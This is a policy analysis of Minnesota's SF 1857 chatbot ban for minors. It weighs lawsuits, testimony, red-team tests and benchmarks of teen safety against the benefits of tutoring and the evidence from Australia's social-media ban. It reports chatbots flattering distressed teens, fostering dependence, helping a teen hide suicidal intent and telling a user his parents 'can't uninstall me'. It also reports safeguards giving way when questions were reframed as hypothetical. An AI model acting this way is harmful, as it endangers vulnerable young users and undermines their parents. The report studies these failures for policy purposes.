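The Minnesota Family Council writes that chatbot interactions have "directly led" to the suicides of several young people. Its source is a September 2025 US Senate hearing at which three parents testified under oath. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reproduces their testimony. Parents can testify to what a chatbot wrote and how their child changed, but they cannot know that nothing else was responsible, as "directly" implies. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles and treats the lawsuits as unadjudicated allegations, which do not establish that chatbots caused harm or how often such harm occurs.

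### How a chatbot could harm a child

The usual explanation of how chatbots harm minors is that a company tunes a chatbot to hold attention, the chatbot agrees with whatever the user types, its safeguards weaken as the conversation goes on, and the user becomes attached to it and turns less to people who could help. Researchers have better evidence for some of these steps than for others.

Maye Quade told the Senate Commerce committee that companies program chatbots for maximum engagement and that chatbots never end a conversation, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary. Her description fits companion chatbots better than general-purpose ones. Megan Garcia, one of the parents at the Senate hearing, cited public reports that the average Character.AI user spends more than two hours a day on the service, while OpenAI says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. *AI chatbots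 and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review led by researchers at the counseling service Crisis Text Line, says companies explicitly build companions for engagement and emotional connection, a goal that can conflict with setting limits in a crisis. Long sessions alone don't prove that a company tuned its product to produce them, because people also spend hours on things they enjoy. Internal design documents would be better evidence, and an attorney general could demand them.

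The evidence is stronger for harm from chatbots agreeing too readily with users, because researchers can test this in experiments. People tend to give high ratings to replies that please them, so training on those ratings can produce sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, cite research in which a single exchange with a sycophantic AI made participants more sure of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict. Users also prefer and trust sycophantic replies, according to *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, so a company that made its chatbot more willing to disagree might lose customers.

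Chatbots can endanger distressed teenagers by agreeing with them. Nagata and colleagues describe a simulation in which 90% of companion and emotional-support chatbots supported a depressed adolescent's plan to withdraw from people and talk only to AI companions. Zuromski and colleagues describe another scenario, in which a fictional girl wrote that she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity" and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea, apparently missing the euphemism for suicide.

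Safeguards can fail when a conversation runs long or the user applies pressure. Zuromski and colleagues cite one study in which unsafe content increased from turn to turn. In another, researchers first stated that the user was at high risk, then reframed their questions as hypothetical or academic. Most models soon gave enough information to answer the original question. One likely reason is that an early warning sign becomes a smaller part of the text the model works from as the conversation grows. These tests usually involve no more than a few dozen messages, but the teenagers in the lawsuits used chatbots for months. Nobody has measured how well safeguards work over that period.

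Displacement is the hardest step to establish because it depends on whom the child would otherwise have told. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyzes teen-relevant Reddit posts and sorts them into 53 topics. In these discussions, users often confide in an AI companion first because it is always available, and some come to depend on it or substitute it for friends. People who post about relying too heavily on a chatbot aren't a representative sample, so the posts can't establish how common this is. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of well-being studies, describes displacement as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured across a population.

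A chatbot could reduce this risk by referring users to human help, but it is unclear whether users follow the referral. Zuromski and colleagues describe a study of adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported contacting a crisis line, even though the chatbots had referred them to one. Some might not have called anyway. The reviewers found no comparable research on young people.

### The lawsuits and testimony

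Sewell Setzer III of Florida died by suicide in 2024 at age 14, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia, his mother, sued the company, its founders and Google. She testified that the chatbots engaged Sewell in sexual role play, posed as romantic partners and as a licensed therapist, and never told him to seek human help when he confided suicidal thoughts. She also argues that he had become increasingly isolated from real life (Fortune, 2025).

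Garcia told senators that Character.AI had not let her see her son's last messages, claiming they were trade secrets. Without those messages, outsiders can't easily check either side's account. Newstalk ZB reports that the company said it had invested substantially in safety. In May 2025, a judge ruled against the company's claim that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Neither the company's statement nor the ruling establishes what caused Sewell's death.

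Juliana Peralta's case became public on the day of the Senate hearing, where Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media mentioned her alongside Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that the parents of a 13-year-old sued Character.AI the same day, claiming that its AI contributed to their child's suicide. "Contributed" is more cautious than the Minnesota Family Council's "directly led" because it leaves room for other causes.

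Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT, which his parents had thought of as a study tool. His father, Matthew Raine, testified that ChatGPT began as a homework helper, became a confidant and ended as a "suicide coach." He said it discouraged Adam from letting his family discover his intentions and offered to write a suicide note. He also said that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in six months, six times as often as Adam did. That count, which supporters of SF 1857 repeat, is weaker evidence than the specific replies because it would include any messages urging Adam to call a suicide hotline.

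The Raine case matters to SF 1857 because a ban limited to AI companions might not have covered ChatGPT. Under the bill's broader chatbot definition, the family could point to a reply in which ChatGPT told Adam it was "still your friend." Adam used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI told NPR after the hearing they were redesigning their chatbots to be safer.

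The third parent, a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe, described a son who survived. He had autism and had been a happy, social teenager before he downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when the app store rated it suitable from age 12. Within months he was having daily panic attacks and had lost 20 pounds. Doe said he began hurting himself at the time a chatbot told him self-harm felt good and other chatbots blamed his parents. He was in residential treatment when she testified. The family had limited his screen time, used parental controls and kept him off social media, which supports the sponsors' view that parents can't manage the risk alone.

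The timing Doe described is better evidence than her son's chatbot use alone, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Nagata and colleagues put the peak age at which mental disorders begin at 14.5 years, so some teenagers would become seriously ill soon after downloading any popular app. Doe also said that Character.AI had moved her case into arbitration under a contract that capped its liability at $100. Arbitration is private, so the public can't use any evidence that stays there to judge who is right.

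Many newer cases are against OpenAI. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court, including one by a father who alleges that ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions led his 15-year-old son to suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix count five private complaints in total that week. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, it is still an open question in these cases whether the law can hold the developer responsible at all.

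Case reports cannot show how often chatbots harm minors, however many are collected. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarizes a 2026 review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which adolescents accounted for a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes. ChatGPT and Character.AI appeared most often. Both findings could reflect real danger, but journalists are also more likely to cover the death of a child, and popular products will appear in more cases even if they are no more harmful than others.

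Chatbot use and suicidal behavior are both common among teenagers, so the two can easily coincide by chance. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites surveys in which 64% of teenagers had used a chatbot and 9.5% of high school students had attempted suicide. If the two were unrelated, about 6% of teenagers would still have done both. Chat logs are therefore more important evidence than chatbot use alone, because they can show whether a chatbot encouraged suicidal behavior, discouraged a child from telling anyone or repeatedly recommended help.

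OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions, according to Diel and colleagues. The estimate comes from the company's own software and includes adults. It measures distress rather than harm, because it counts people who were in distress while using ChatGPT, whether ChatGPT made them worse, helped them or had no effect.

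### Tests with invented teenagers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by posing as teenagers and giving many chatbots the same messages. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published one of the best-known tests in August 2025. Its researchers invented three 13-year-olds who asked ChatGPT about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders or drugs. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that each persona had 20 prepared prompts. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* reports that the group sent 1,200 prompts in total and labeled more than half of the responses dangerous. That total suggests that the group sent each prompt about 20 times. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could often get an answer by claiming that the question was for a presentation or a friend.

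A real teenager could use the same trick. But the group wrote its prompts to find failures, so "more than half" does not measure how often 13-year-olds ordinarily receive dangerous replies. Any test with prompts written for that purpose has the same limit.

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, compared companion chatbots with general-purpose ones. They tested 25 products on three scenarios in which a teenager raised suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. Two pediatricians, who did not know which chatbot had produced each of the 75 conversations, judged 83% of the general-purpose chatbots' responses appropriate, compared with 22% of the companions'. The general-purpose chatbots referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 22 of 30 conversations, and the companions did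 so in 5 of 45.

The sample was small and the products date from 2025, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It supports restricting companion chatbots more clearly than restricting ChatGPT. General-purpose chatbots still gave an unsatisfactory response about one time in six, in situations where a bad answer could do serious harm.

Some general-purpose products did much worse. Torney told senators that Meta AI responded with appropriate help in only about one in five conversations in which Common Sense Media's testers, using teen accounts, made obvious references to suicide. Meta AI also encouraged testers who described severe eating disorders, and it brought up suicide plans again in later conversations. In November 2025 the group reported on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, again using teen accounts where it could. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* reports that the four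 did better in short exchanges that explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm. They still tended to miss signs of psychosis, eating disorders, mania and other conditions that affect about 20% of young people, according to Education Week (2025).

These results are the main support for Maye Quade's mention of eating disorders, and they show that chatbots have given harmful advice to people posing as teenagers with an eating disorder. Evidence that chatbots cause eating disorders is much weaker. Nagata and colleagues cite a study of Mexican youth in which those who used generative AI more were less satisfied with their bodies, and a study of 600 Pakistani students that found a similar result for exposure to AI-generated content. Neither study's design can establish that exposure to AI came before the dissatisfaction, and the second study concerns material such as idealized images as much as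 conversations with chatbots.

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten popular chatbots by posing as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. Eight of the chatbots helped them plan violent attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Character.AI also encouraged violence in seven cases. A ban for minors would stop a 13-year-old from getting this help but not a 20-year-old, so this evidence supports safeguards for everyone at least as much as it supports an age limit.

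### Whether newer models are safer

Companies replace their models every few months, so a test from 2025 may not show what a teenager would see now. Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots respond clearly better than before when a simulated teenager explicitly states a wish to die. Chatbots still have trouble with indirect hints and hints spread over several messages, which is how teenagers often disclose suicidal thoughts.

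*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026), one of two 2026 benchmarks that cover newer models, tested seven models with 500 written prompts. Many of the prompts are written as if by adults trying to exploit a child, so the overall scores are of little use here, but four categories concern children who use the chatbot themselves. On emotional dependency, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed 17% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed 44%. In one exchange, a user wrote that their parents had taken away their phone because of an AI friend. An older model, Kimi K2 Thinking, replied that the parents "can't uninstall me" and suggested using a library computer or a school tablet.

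CAREBench tests only one reply at a time and doesn't penalize a chatbot for refusing too much. The researchers scored a hypothetical model that answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request," and it passed 99.9% of the time. A real teenager in distress might find that reply useless or even harmful.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots over whole conversations. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and the researchers turned these into 983 versions that varied how the teenager behaved, for instance by accepting or declining help. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges with each of 18 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. Another model scored the 32,555 conversations against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran everything twice, once with no special instructions and once with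 a prompt telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and how to keep them safe.

| Failure | Without teen prompt | With teen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging or not addressing emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Not responding properly to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

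The prompt greatly reduced the companion-like behavior that SF 1857 targets. It did not reduce failures involving indirect signs of suicide risk, which are the failures most relevant to the sponsors' claims about deaths. The rate of improper responses to self-harm also stayed close to 75% in conversations where the subject came up.

The overall figures overstate how often chatbots failed, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario. In individual versions without the prompt, the failure rate was about 20% when the teenager accepted outside help and 24% when the teenager declined it. The automated scoring usually matched the clinicians on whether a criterion applied, but agreed with them less well on whether a reply met it.

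SAFE-Teen provides good evidence that pressure weakens safeguards, because the researchers copied a conversation at the point where a chatbot set a limit and continued the copies in different ways. When the teenager pushed back, failures on mental health diagnosis and substance misuse rose by about 12 percentage points without the prompt. When the teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt and 1.6 points with it.

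Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models write before they reply. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it noted the risk but did not plan every required action, and 14% when it planned them all. In the few cases where the reasoning noted a risk and then skipped or delayed a step, it was almost always because the teenager had refused help. This is a form of the agreement problem, since a counselor would not normally drop the subject because a suicidal teenager asked.

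Newer models are not always safer. Without the teen prompt, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, both recent models. With the prompt, rates ranged from 7.5% to 43.6%. This range under identical instructions suggests that developers can prevent many failures, as TechNet's preference for safety rules assumes. But every model still had some failures, which supports Maye Quade's argument that safeguards will sometimes fail.

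SAFE-Teen tested models through developer interfaces, not the apps teenagers use, which may add filters, parental controls or their own teen instructions. The Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 test of ChatGPT's teen version is closer to real use in that respect. SAFE-Teen also left out companion services such as Character.AI, which had the worst results in the 2025 tests.

### Surveys of teenagers and young adults

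Unlike tests, surveys can cover real users. Nagata and colleagues describe a survey of 3,466 US adolescents, more than 60% of whom had used conversational chatbots. About 15% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13% reported that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported both more often than older ones.

Those numbers are alarming, and even if most of the reports were mistaken, the rest would far outnumber the lawsuits. But the numbers depend on what teenagers remember and how they interpret "encouraged." Some may have counted conversations in which a chatbot discussed self-harm because they had asked about it. The figures also don't show how many teenagers acted on what they read.

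Other surveys link distress to particular kinds of use. In one study that Nagata and colleagues cite, young adults who used generative AI for emotional support had higher levels of depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning and exploration had lower levels of both. Among Chinese college students, depression was associated with using AI for companionship but not with using it to learn. If teenagers follow the same pattern, a rule aimed at companionship would fit the evidence better than SF 1857's second engrossment, which does not exempt schoolwork.

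Most of these surveys question people only once, so they can't show whether lonely teenagers seek out chatbots, chatbots make teenagers lonelier, or something else, such as bullying, leads to both. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* explains that a statistical model of such data can't establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, even if it appears to trace a path from one to the other. The same caution applies to favorable results. According to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a large study of Japanese adults linked companion use to better well-being, especially among lonely people, but happier people might use companions differently.

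### Studies that follow people over time

Following the same people over time can help separate cause from effect. In a study of Chinese adolescents that Nagata and colleagues describe, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Teenagers in distress became dependent partly because they used AI to escape their problems or to feel connected to someone.

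This is the most direct evidence on the question for minors, and it counts against the simplest version of the sponsors' argument, that chatbots make healthy children ill. It does not show that chatbots are safe, because an average across a large group can hide serious harm to a few, and dependence is different from receiving an unsafe reply in a crisis. A chatbot could still make an already depressed teenager worse off by agreeing that nobody else would understand.

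*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports that heavier chatbot use is associated with more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use over time. But much of the research on companionship involves adults. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) warns that findings about younger adults' dependence on chatbots do not automatically apply to adolescents, though it considers harm plausible because adolescents are at a sensitive stage of development.

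Randomized trials, which assign people to a product by chance, would be better still. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* notes that most of them test therapeutic chatbots, which are designed by specialists to deliver a particular treatment and reduce symptoms in the short term in some studies. Research on companion chatbots is mostly observational or based on interviews. A good result for a therapeutic chatbot doesn't establish that Character.AI is safe. It would also be unethical to assign suicidal teenagers to a companion to find out whether it harms them.

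*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes long-term evidence on adolescents as still limited. There is even less evidence on suicide. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young chatbot users to see whether their suicide risk or use of treatment changed. They propose following high-risk adolescents who already use chatbots, asking them several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to for support, and comparing the answers with their chatbot conversations. Such a study could test whether a chatbot displaces a parent or therapist, although the chat logs would be extremely sensitive.

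Without waiting for those results, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory in 2025 that recommends healthy boundaries with simulated relationships and different AI products for adolescents than for adults. At the Senate hearing, the association's Mitch Prinstein asked Congress to stop AI from posing as a therapist and to require clear, persistent notices that users are talking to a bot. He did not ask Congress to keep minors off chatbots altogether. Torney went further on companions and asked Congress to limit access for everyone under 18.

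In September 2026, Nagata and colleagues still drew on the association's advisory in their guidance to pediatricians. They argue that regulation should go beyond age restrictions, because minors can get around age checks and chatbots can then give them harmful content. They want minimum safety standards that include mandatory crisis detection and referral to mental health services, neither of which SF 1857 requires.

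## What a ban would take away and whether it would work

TechNet objects that SF 1857 would cut children off from useful tools. This objection holds only if the tools help children and the amended bill would cover them. Supporters of the ban also have to show that it would work, because it protects nobody if minors keep using the same chatbots under a false age.

### What minors use chatbots for

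Most American teenagers have used chatbots, far more of them for information or schoolwork than for company. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. Of all respondents, 57% had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun, while 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

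More than one in four teenagers used chatbots daily, and over half of those daily users did so several times a day or more, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. Pew figures repeated in the newsletter Ben's Bites show that 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. SF 1857 most clearly covers Character.AI, which had few teenage users even before it shut minors out of open-ended chat. The bill's effect on ChatGPT, the most popular product, is uncertain.

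Younger children use chatbots too. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Overall, 67% had used a chatbot, and 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had. Among children who used any form of AI, 89% used it for fun and 85% for schoolwork.

Estimates of emotional use vary widely. In the Common Sense Media survey, 37% of AI users, or about a third of all the children, had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. That is well above Pew's 12%, but discussing a personal problem, such as an annoying brother, isn't always emotional support. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by November 2025. Use was much more common at 18 to 21 than at 12 to 14, so the figure for minors alone is probably lower.

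Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives a much larger number and describes companion use as mainstream teenage behavior, but the survey counted any "digital friends or characters" that teenagers could talk to. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) points out that this included ChatGPT and Claude, so the survey doesn't show that three in four teenagers use products like Character.AI.

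Common Sense Media found that 48% of children who had trouble making friends had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who did not. A ban would therefore take the most from children who struggle to make friends. Whether that would hurt or help them depends on what the chatbot was doing for them. In the survey of 12- to 21-year-olds, 91.7% of those who had asked for mental health advice called it somewhat or very helpful, but these ratings are a poor guide because people tend to like chatbots that agree with them and may rate bad advice highly. And 63.3% had told nobody that they were asking, so in most cases no parent or doctor was in a position to notice.

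### Evidence that the tools help

TechNet's argument relies most obviously on the benefit of homework help. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) found in a spring survey of 1,017 teenagers that 70% used AI for schoolwork. Two-thirds of those users agreed that it helped them understand the work, but 39% felt they were missing out on learning, and 25% sometimes used an answer unchanged. Most (68%) used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and only 14% used a program built for tutoring.

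The choice of tool can affect whether students learn. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams they took without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance did not lower exam performance.

Google got better results in Sierra Leone with Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of its Gemini chatbot. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 math classrooms, half of which used Gemini in two lessons a week for eight weeks. Scores in the Gemini classrooms rose 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.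 Google was testing its own product, though an outside firm wrote and ran the exams.

The trial is weak evidence about how Gemini would affect a Minnesota teenager using it alone at night, because teachers planned the lessons, students worked in pairs, and a class discussion followed. Qualified teachers are also scarce in Sierra Leone, which leaves more room for improvement. Students who were already good at math gained the most.

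A two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, had more modest results under conditions closer to Minnesota's. Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned some grades to practice math on Khan Academy, an online learning platform where students could open an AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. The students had scored below grade level and already attended daily remedial sessions. Their scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, compared with roughly 0.3 for programs with human tutors. Khan Academy without AI produces similar gains, so the AI tutor may have added nothing.

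Almost all the students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake. Just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way."

The most relevant mental health trial tested an app from Woebot Health. In *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, Gleason, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 141 patients aged 13 to 17 at a children's hospital to either the app or four online group sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy, a standard treatment for depression. After four weeks, depression scores were 0.67 points lower on a 24-point scale in the app group than in the therapy group. That difference is too small to show that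 the app was better, but the result ruled out the app being worse by two points, the limit the researchers had set.

The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either treatment helped. It excluded teenagers who had recently attempted suicide or had a plan to, and several of the researchers worked for Woebot Health. The app also had safeguards that an ordinary chatbot lacks, including an alert to hospital staff when a teenager confirmed they were in crisis. The version in the trial was never on sale, and Woebot's general app is no longer available, according to *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*.

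*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomized trials and found that chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations on average. But the review covers people aged 15 to 39, and the reliable results came from chatbots that select replies from a stored set. The evidence was inconclusive for generative chatbots, which include ChatGPT and Character.AI.

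### Which of these tools the bill would reach

The bill's second engrossment covers generative AI that conveys humanity, emotions or desires, so it would not apply to some useful tools, and it is unclear whether it would apply to others.

| Tool | Measured benefit | Would the second engrossment cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's Guided Learning | 0.258 standard deviations in math over eight weeks | Depends on its manner |
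| Khanmigo | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, similar to practice without AI | Depends on its manner |
| Woebot's app for teenagers | No worse than brief group therapy | Probably not, if its replies were not generative |
| ChatGPT for homework | Mixed; unrestricted GPT-4 lowered later exam scores | Depends on its manner |
| AI summaries in search results | Not tested in these trials | Probably not, because they are not a conversation |

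The companion clause bars only generative chatbots. Read literally, it could bar minors from using a generative math tutor that is too friendly but let them use Woebot, which is not generative, even though its makers designed it to build rapport with users.

A tutor probably doesn't need to sound human to work. In the Sierra Leone trial, about three-quarters of Gemini's messages contained questions that guided students toward an answer, and Google could keep the questions while removing any suggestion that Gemini has feelings. But the trial did not compare different tones, and a cheerful manner may have helped keep students interested.

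TechNet's objection therefore depends heavily on how companies would respond. If OpenAI offered an impersonal ChatGPT that satisfied the bill, minors would lose very little homework help. If it excluded minors because it judged the legal risk too high, most teenagers who use AI for schoolwork would lose their main tool. Some would miss it more than others. Among teenagers with a formal plan for special education or disability support, 44% had adjusted an AI tool to their learning needs, compared with 34% of those without one. Common Sense Media warns against blanket bans for this reason.

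### What happened in Australia

No government has yet published results that settle whether banning chatbots for minors works. The closest large test is Australia's social media law, which since December 10, 2025, has required platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. It covers ten services that the regulator identified before the start date, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. The law does not penalize children or parents.

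Platforms cut off about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact* reports more than 310,000 further removals by the end of March. These figures don't show how many children lost access, because one child can have several accounts and can open another after losing one.

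eSafety's survey *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better picture of what children did. It compares the answers 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave just before the law took effect with their answers in March and April.

| | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
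| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Had used Pinterest in the past four weeks | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only a twentieth. About 13% of the children no longer had an account, and most of them kept using the platforms, for instance by watching videos while logged out. Children also reported using social media about as often as before.

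Because the law applied to the whole country at once, the survey has no comparison group. The children were also a few months older the second time, and older children use more social media, so the ban may have had a slightly larger effect than these figures suggest.

The effect was small mainly because platforms did not enforce the limit. Half of the children who still had an account said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Some platforms also let children repeat the same age check until they passed, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. This can defeat even a fairly good check. If a 15-year-old had a 10% chance of passing each time and the results were independent, five attempts would give a 41% chance of getting in. By the end of March, eSafety (2026) was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

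SF 1857 is stricter, so it might have a larger effect. A chatbot company that never asked users their age would plainly violate its duty to "ensure" that minors stayed out, and it could not let minors chat while logged out. The Australian figures are better evidence of what happens when large companies comply poorly than of what a well-enforced ban can do.

One result does favor the supporters. After three months, the share of Australian children who thought most kids their age used social media had dropped from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer felt that those without it were missing out. Parents felt less pressure to allow what other parents allowed. A change in what families consider normal could reduce use later, even if some children still get past age checks. Such a change would probably matter less for chatbots, since a child who gives up ChatGPT does not lose touch with friends who still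 use it.

### How minors could get around a ban

**False ages** are the simplest way around an age limit. In Australia, 37.1% of the children who still had an account said it listed them as 16 or older. American children already get around age limits on chatbots. OpenAI requires users to be at least 13, as Axios notes, yet most of the 9- to 12-year-olds in Common Sense Media's survey had used a chatbot. Across all ages surveyed, more children named ChatGPT as the AI they used most often than named any other. A stricter check would stop many of them, but 18.2% of the Australian children with accounts said a platform's check had got their age wrong.

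**VPNs** send a user's internet traffic through a server somewhere else, so the user appears to be in that place. Only 7.4% of the Australian account holders said they had used one to keep their account. eSafety suggests that few children needed such workarounds because keeping an account was so easy, so VPN use might rise under a better-enforced law. A state ban is also easier to evade with a VPN than a national one, because a teenager in Minnesota would only have to appear to be in another state, not another country.

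**Borrowed accounts** are harder to detect because they belong to adults. In Australia, 10.9% of the children with accounts said a parent had helped them get around the limit. SF 1857 has no exception for parental consent, so a mother who wanted her son to use ChatGPT for chemistry might log in for him. ChatGPT would then treat him as an adult, and any protections for teenagers would be off.

The ban would be hard to enforce against foreign services. Minnesota could sue a chatbot company with no American office or assets, but might never collect a penalty. It could pressure app stores instead, if a court agreed that a store "distributes" the apps it offers. Even then, a teenager could still open the service in a browser.

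A determined teenager could also run a model at home. Some developers publish their models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces, and anyone with a suitable computer can download them and chat without an account. No company would operate the chatbot. The site that supplied the file might count as a distributor, but it could argue that a model is not a chatbot until someone gives it instructions and a personality. The technical effort would put off most children, but those who managed it would have a chatbot that no company monitors and that offers crisis referrals only if the model happens to produce them.

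School restrictions offer some direct evidence of how teenagers respond when they lose access to AI. Common Sense Media found that 44% of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had run into a block on a school network or device, and that 59% of those had switched to a personal device. Switching did not require lying about their age, yet about four in ten of those blocked did not report doing it, which suggests that even a weak obstacle stops some use.

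### Whether minors would end up somewhere worse

After Australia's social media ban, there was some movement between platforms but no rush to smaller, less careful ones, as opponents of age limits often fear. Use of Pinterest and the photo-sharing app BeReal rose, as did use of Reddit and the streaming site Kick, both of which the ban covers. The video-chat and friend-finding apps in the survey (Yubo, Wizz and Bigo Live) were each used by less than 0.5% of the children. How often children used AI chatbots did not change significantly, so they do not seem to have replaced social media with AI. But most children still had access to the platforms they liked, so they had no need to move.

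Chatbot users might switch to a small competitor more readily than social media users would. A teenager who leaves Instagram leaves friends behind, but a chatbot works just as well if nobody else at school uses it. A companion chatbot that remembers months of conversation would be harder to replace, which could make an attached teenager either more determined to keep it or more likely to give up chatbots altogether.

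If a ban pushes minors to other services, the danger depends on which product they leave. In the 2025 test by Brewster and colleagues, pediatricians judged 17% of general-purpose chatbots' responses to teenagers in trouble inappropriate, compared with 78% of companions' responses. If 100 teenagers each brought such a problem to a general-purpose chatbot, about 17 would get an inappropriate response. If a ban shut all of them out and 22 went to a service as bad as those companions, about 17 would still get one. If more than 22 did, the ban would increase the number of inappropriate responses and also take away the general-purpose chatbots' good ones. The test was small and the products have changed, so 22% is only a rough threshold.

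Teenagers who already use a companion, by contrast, would be no worse off even if they all moved to another of the same quality, and any who stopped would avoid the risk. Displacement is therefore a serious argument against barring minors from ChatGPT but a fairly weak one against barring them from companion services, unless the remaining companions are much worse than the ones the ban removes.

Supporters can plausibly reply that obstacles work best on the youngest children, who have less money and technical skill. The Australian data do not show this yet. Use of restricted platforms fell from 92.4% to 87.8% among 13- to 15-year-olds and from 78.9% to 74.8% among 10- to 12-year-olds. The two drops are nearly the same size, and the younger group's was not statistically significant.

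Among parents whose 10- to 12-year-olds used social media, the share who did not know about it rose from 35.4% before the ban to 49.1% three months later. Some of these children may have started hiding their use, or their parents may have assumed that the law had stopped it. The same could happen with chatbots, and a child who is breaking a rule by using one may be less willing to show a parent a frightening conversation.

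### Banning access or requiring safer design

TechNet prefers regulating how chatbots behave to banning minors from using them. According to Whiteboard Advisors, which publishes a newsletter on education policy, recent state laws usually require regular reminders that the user is talking to AI, limits on tactics such as making a user feel guilty for leaving, and procedures for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

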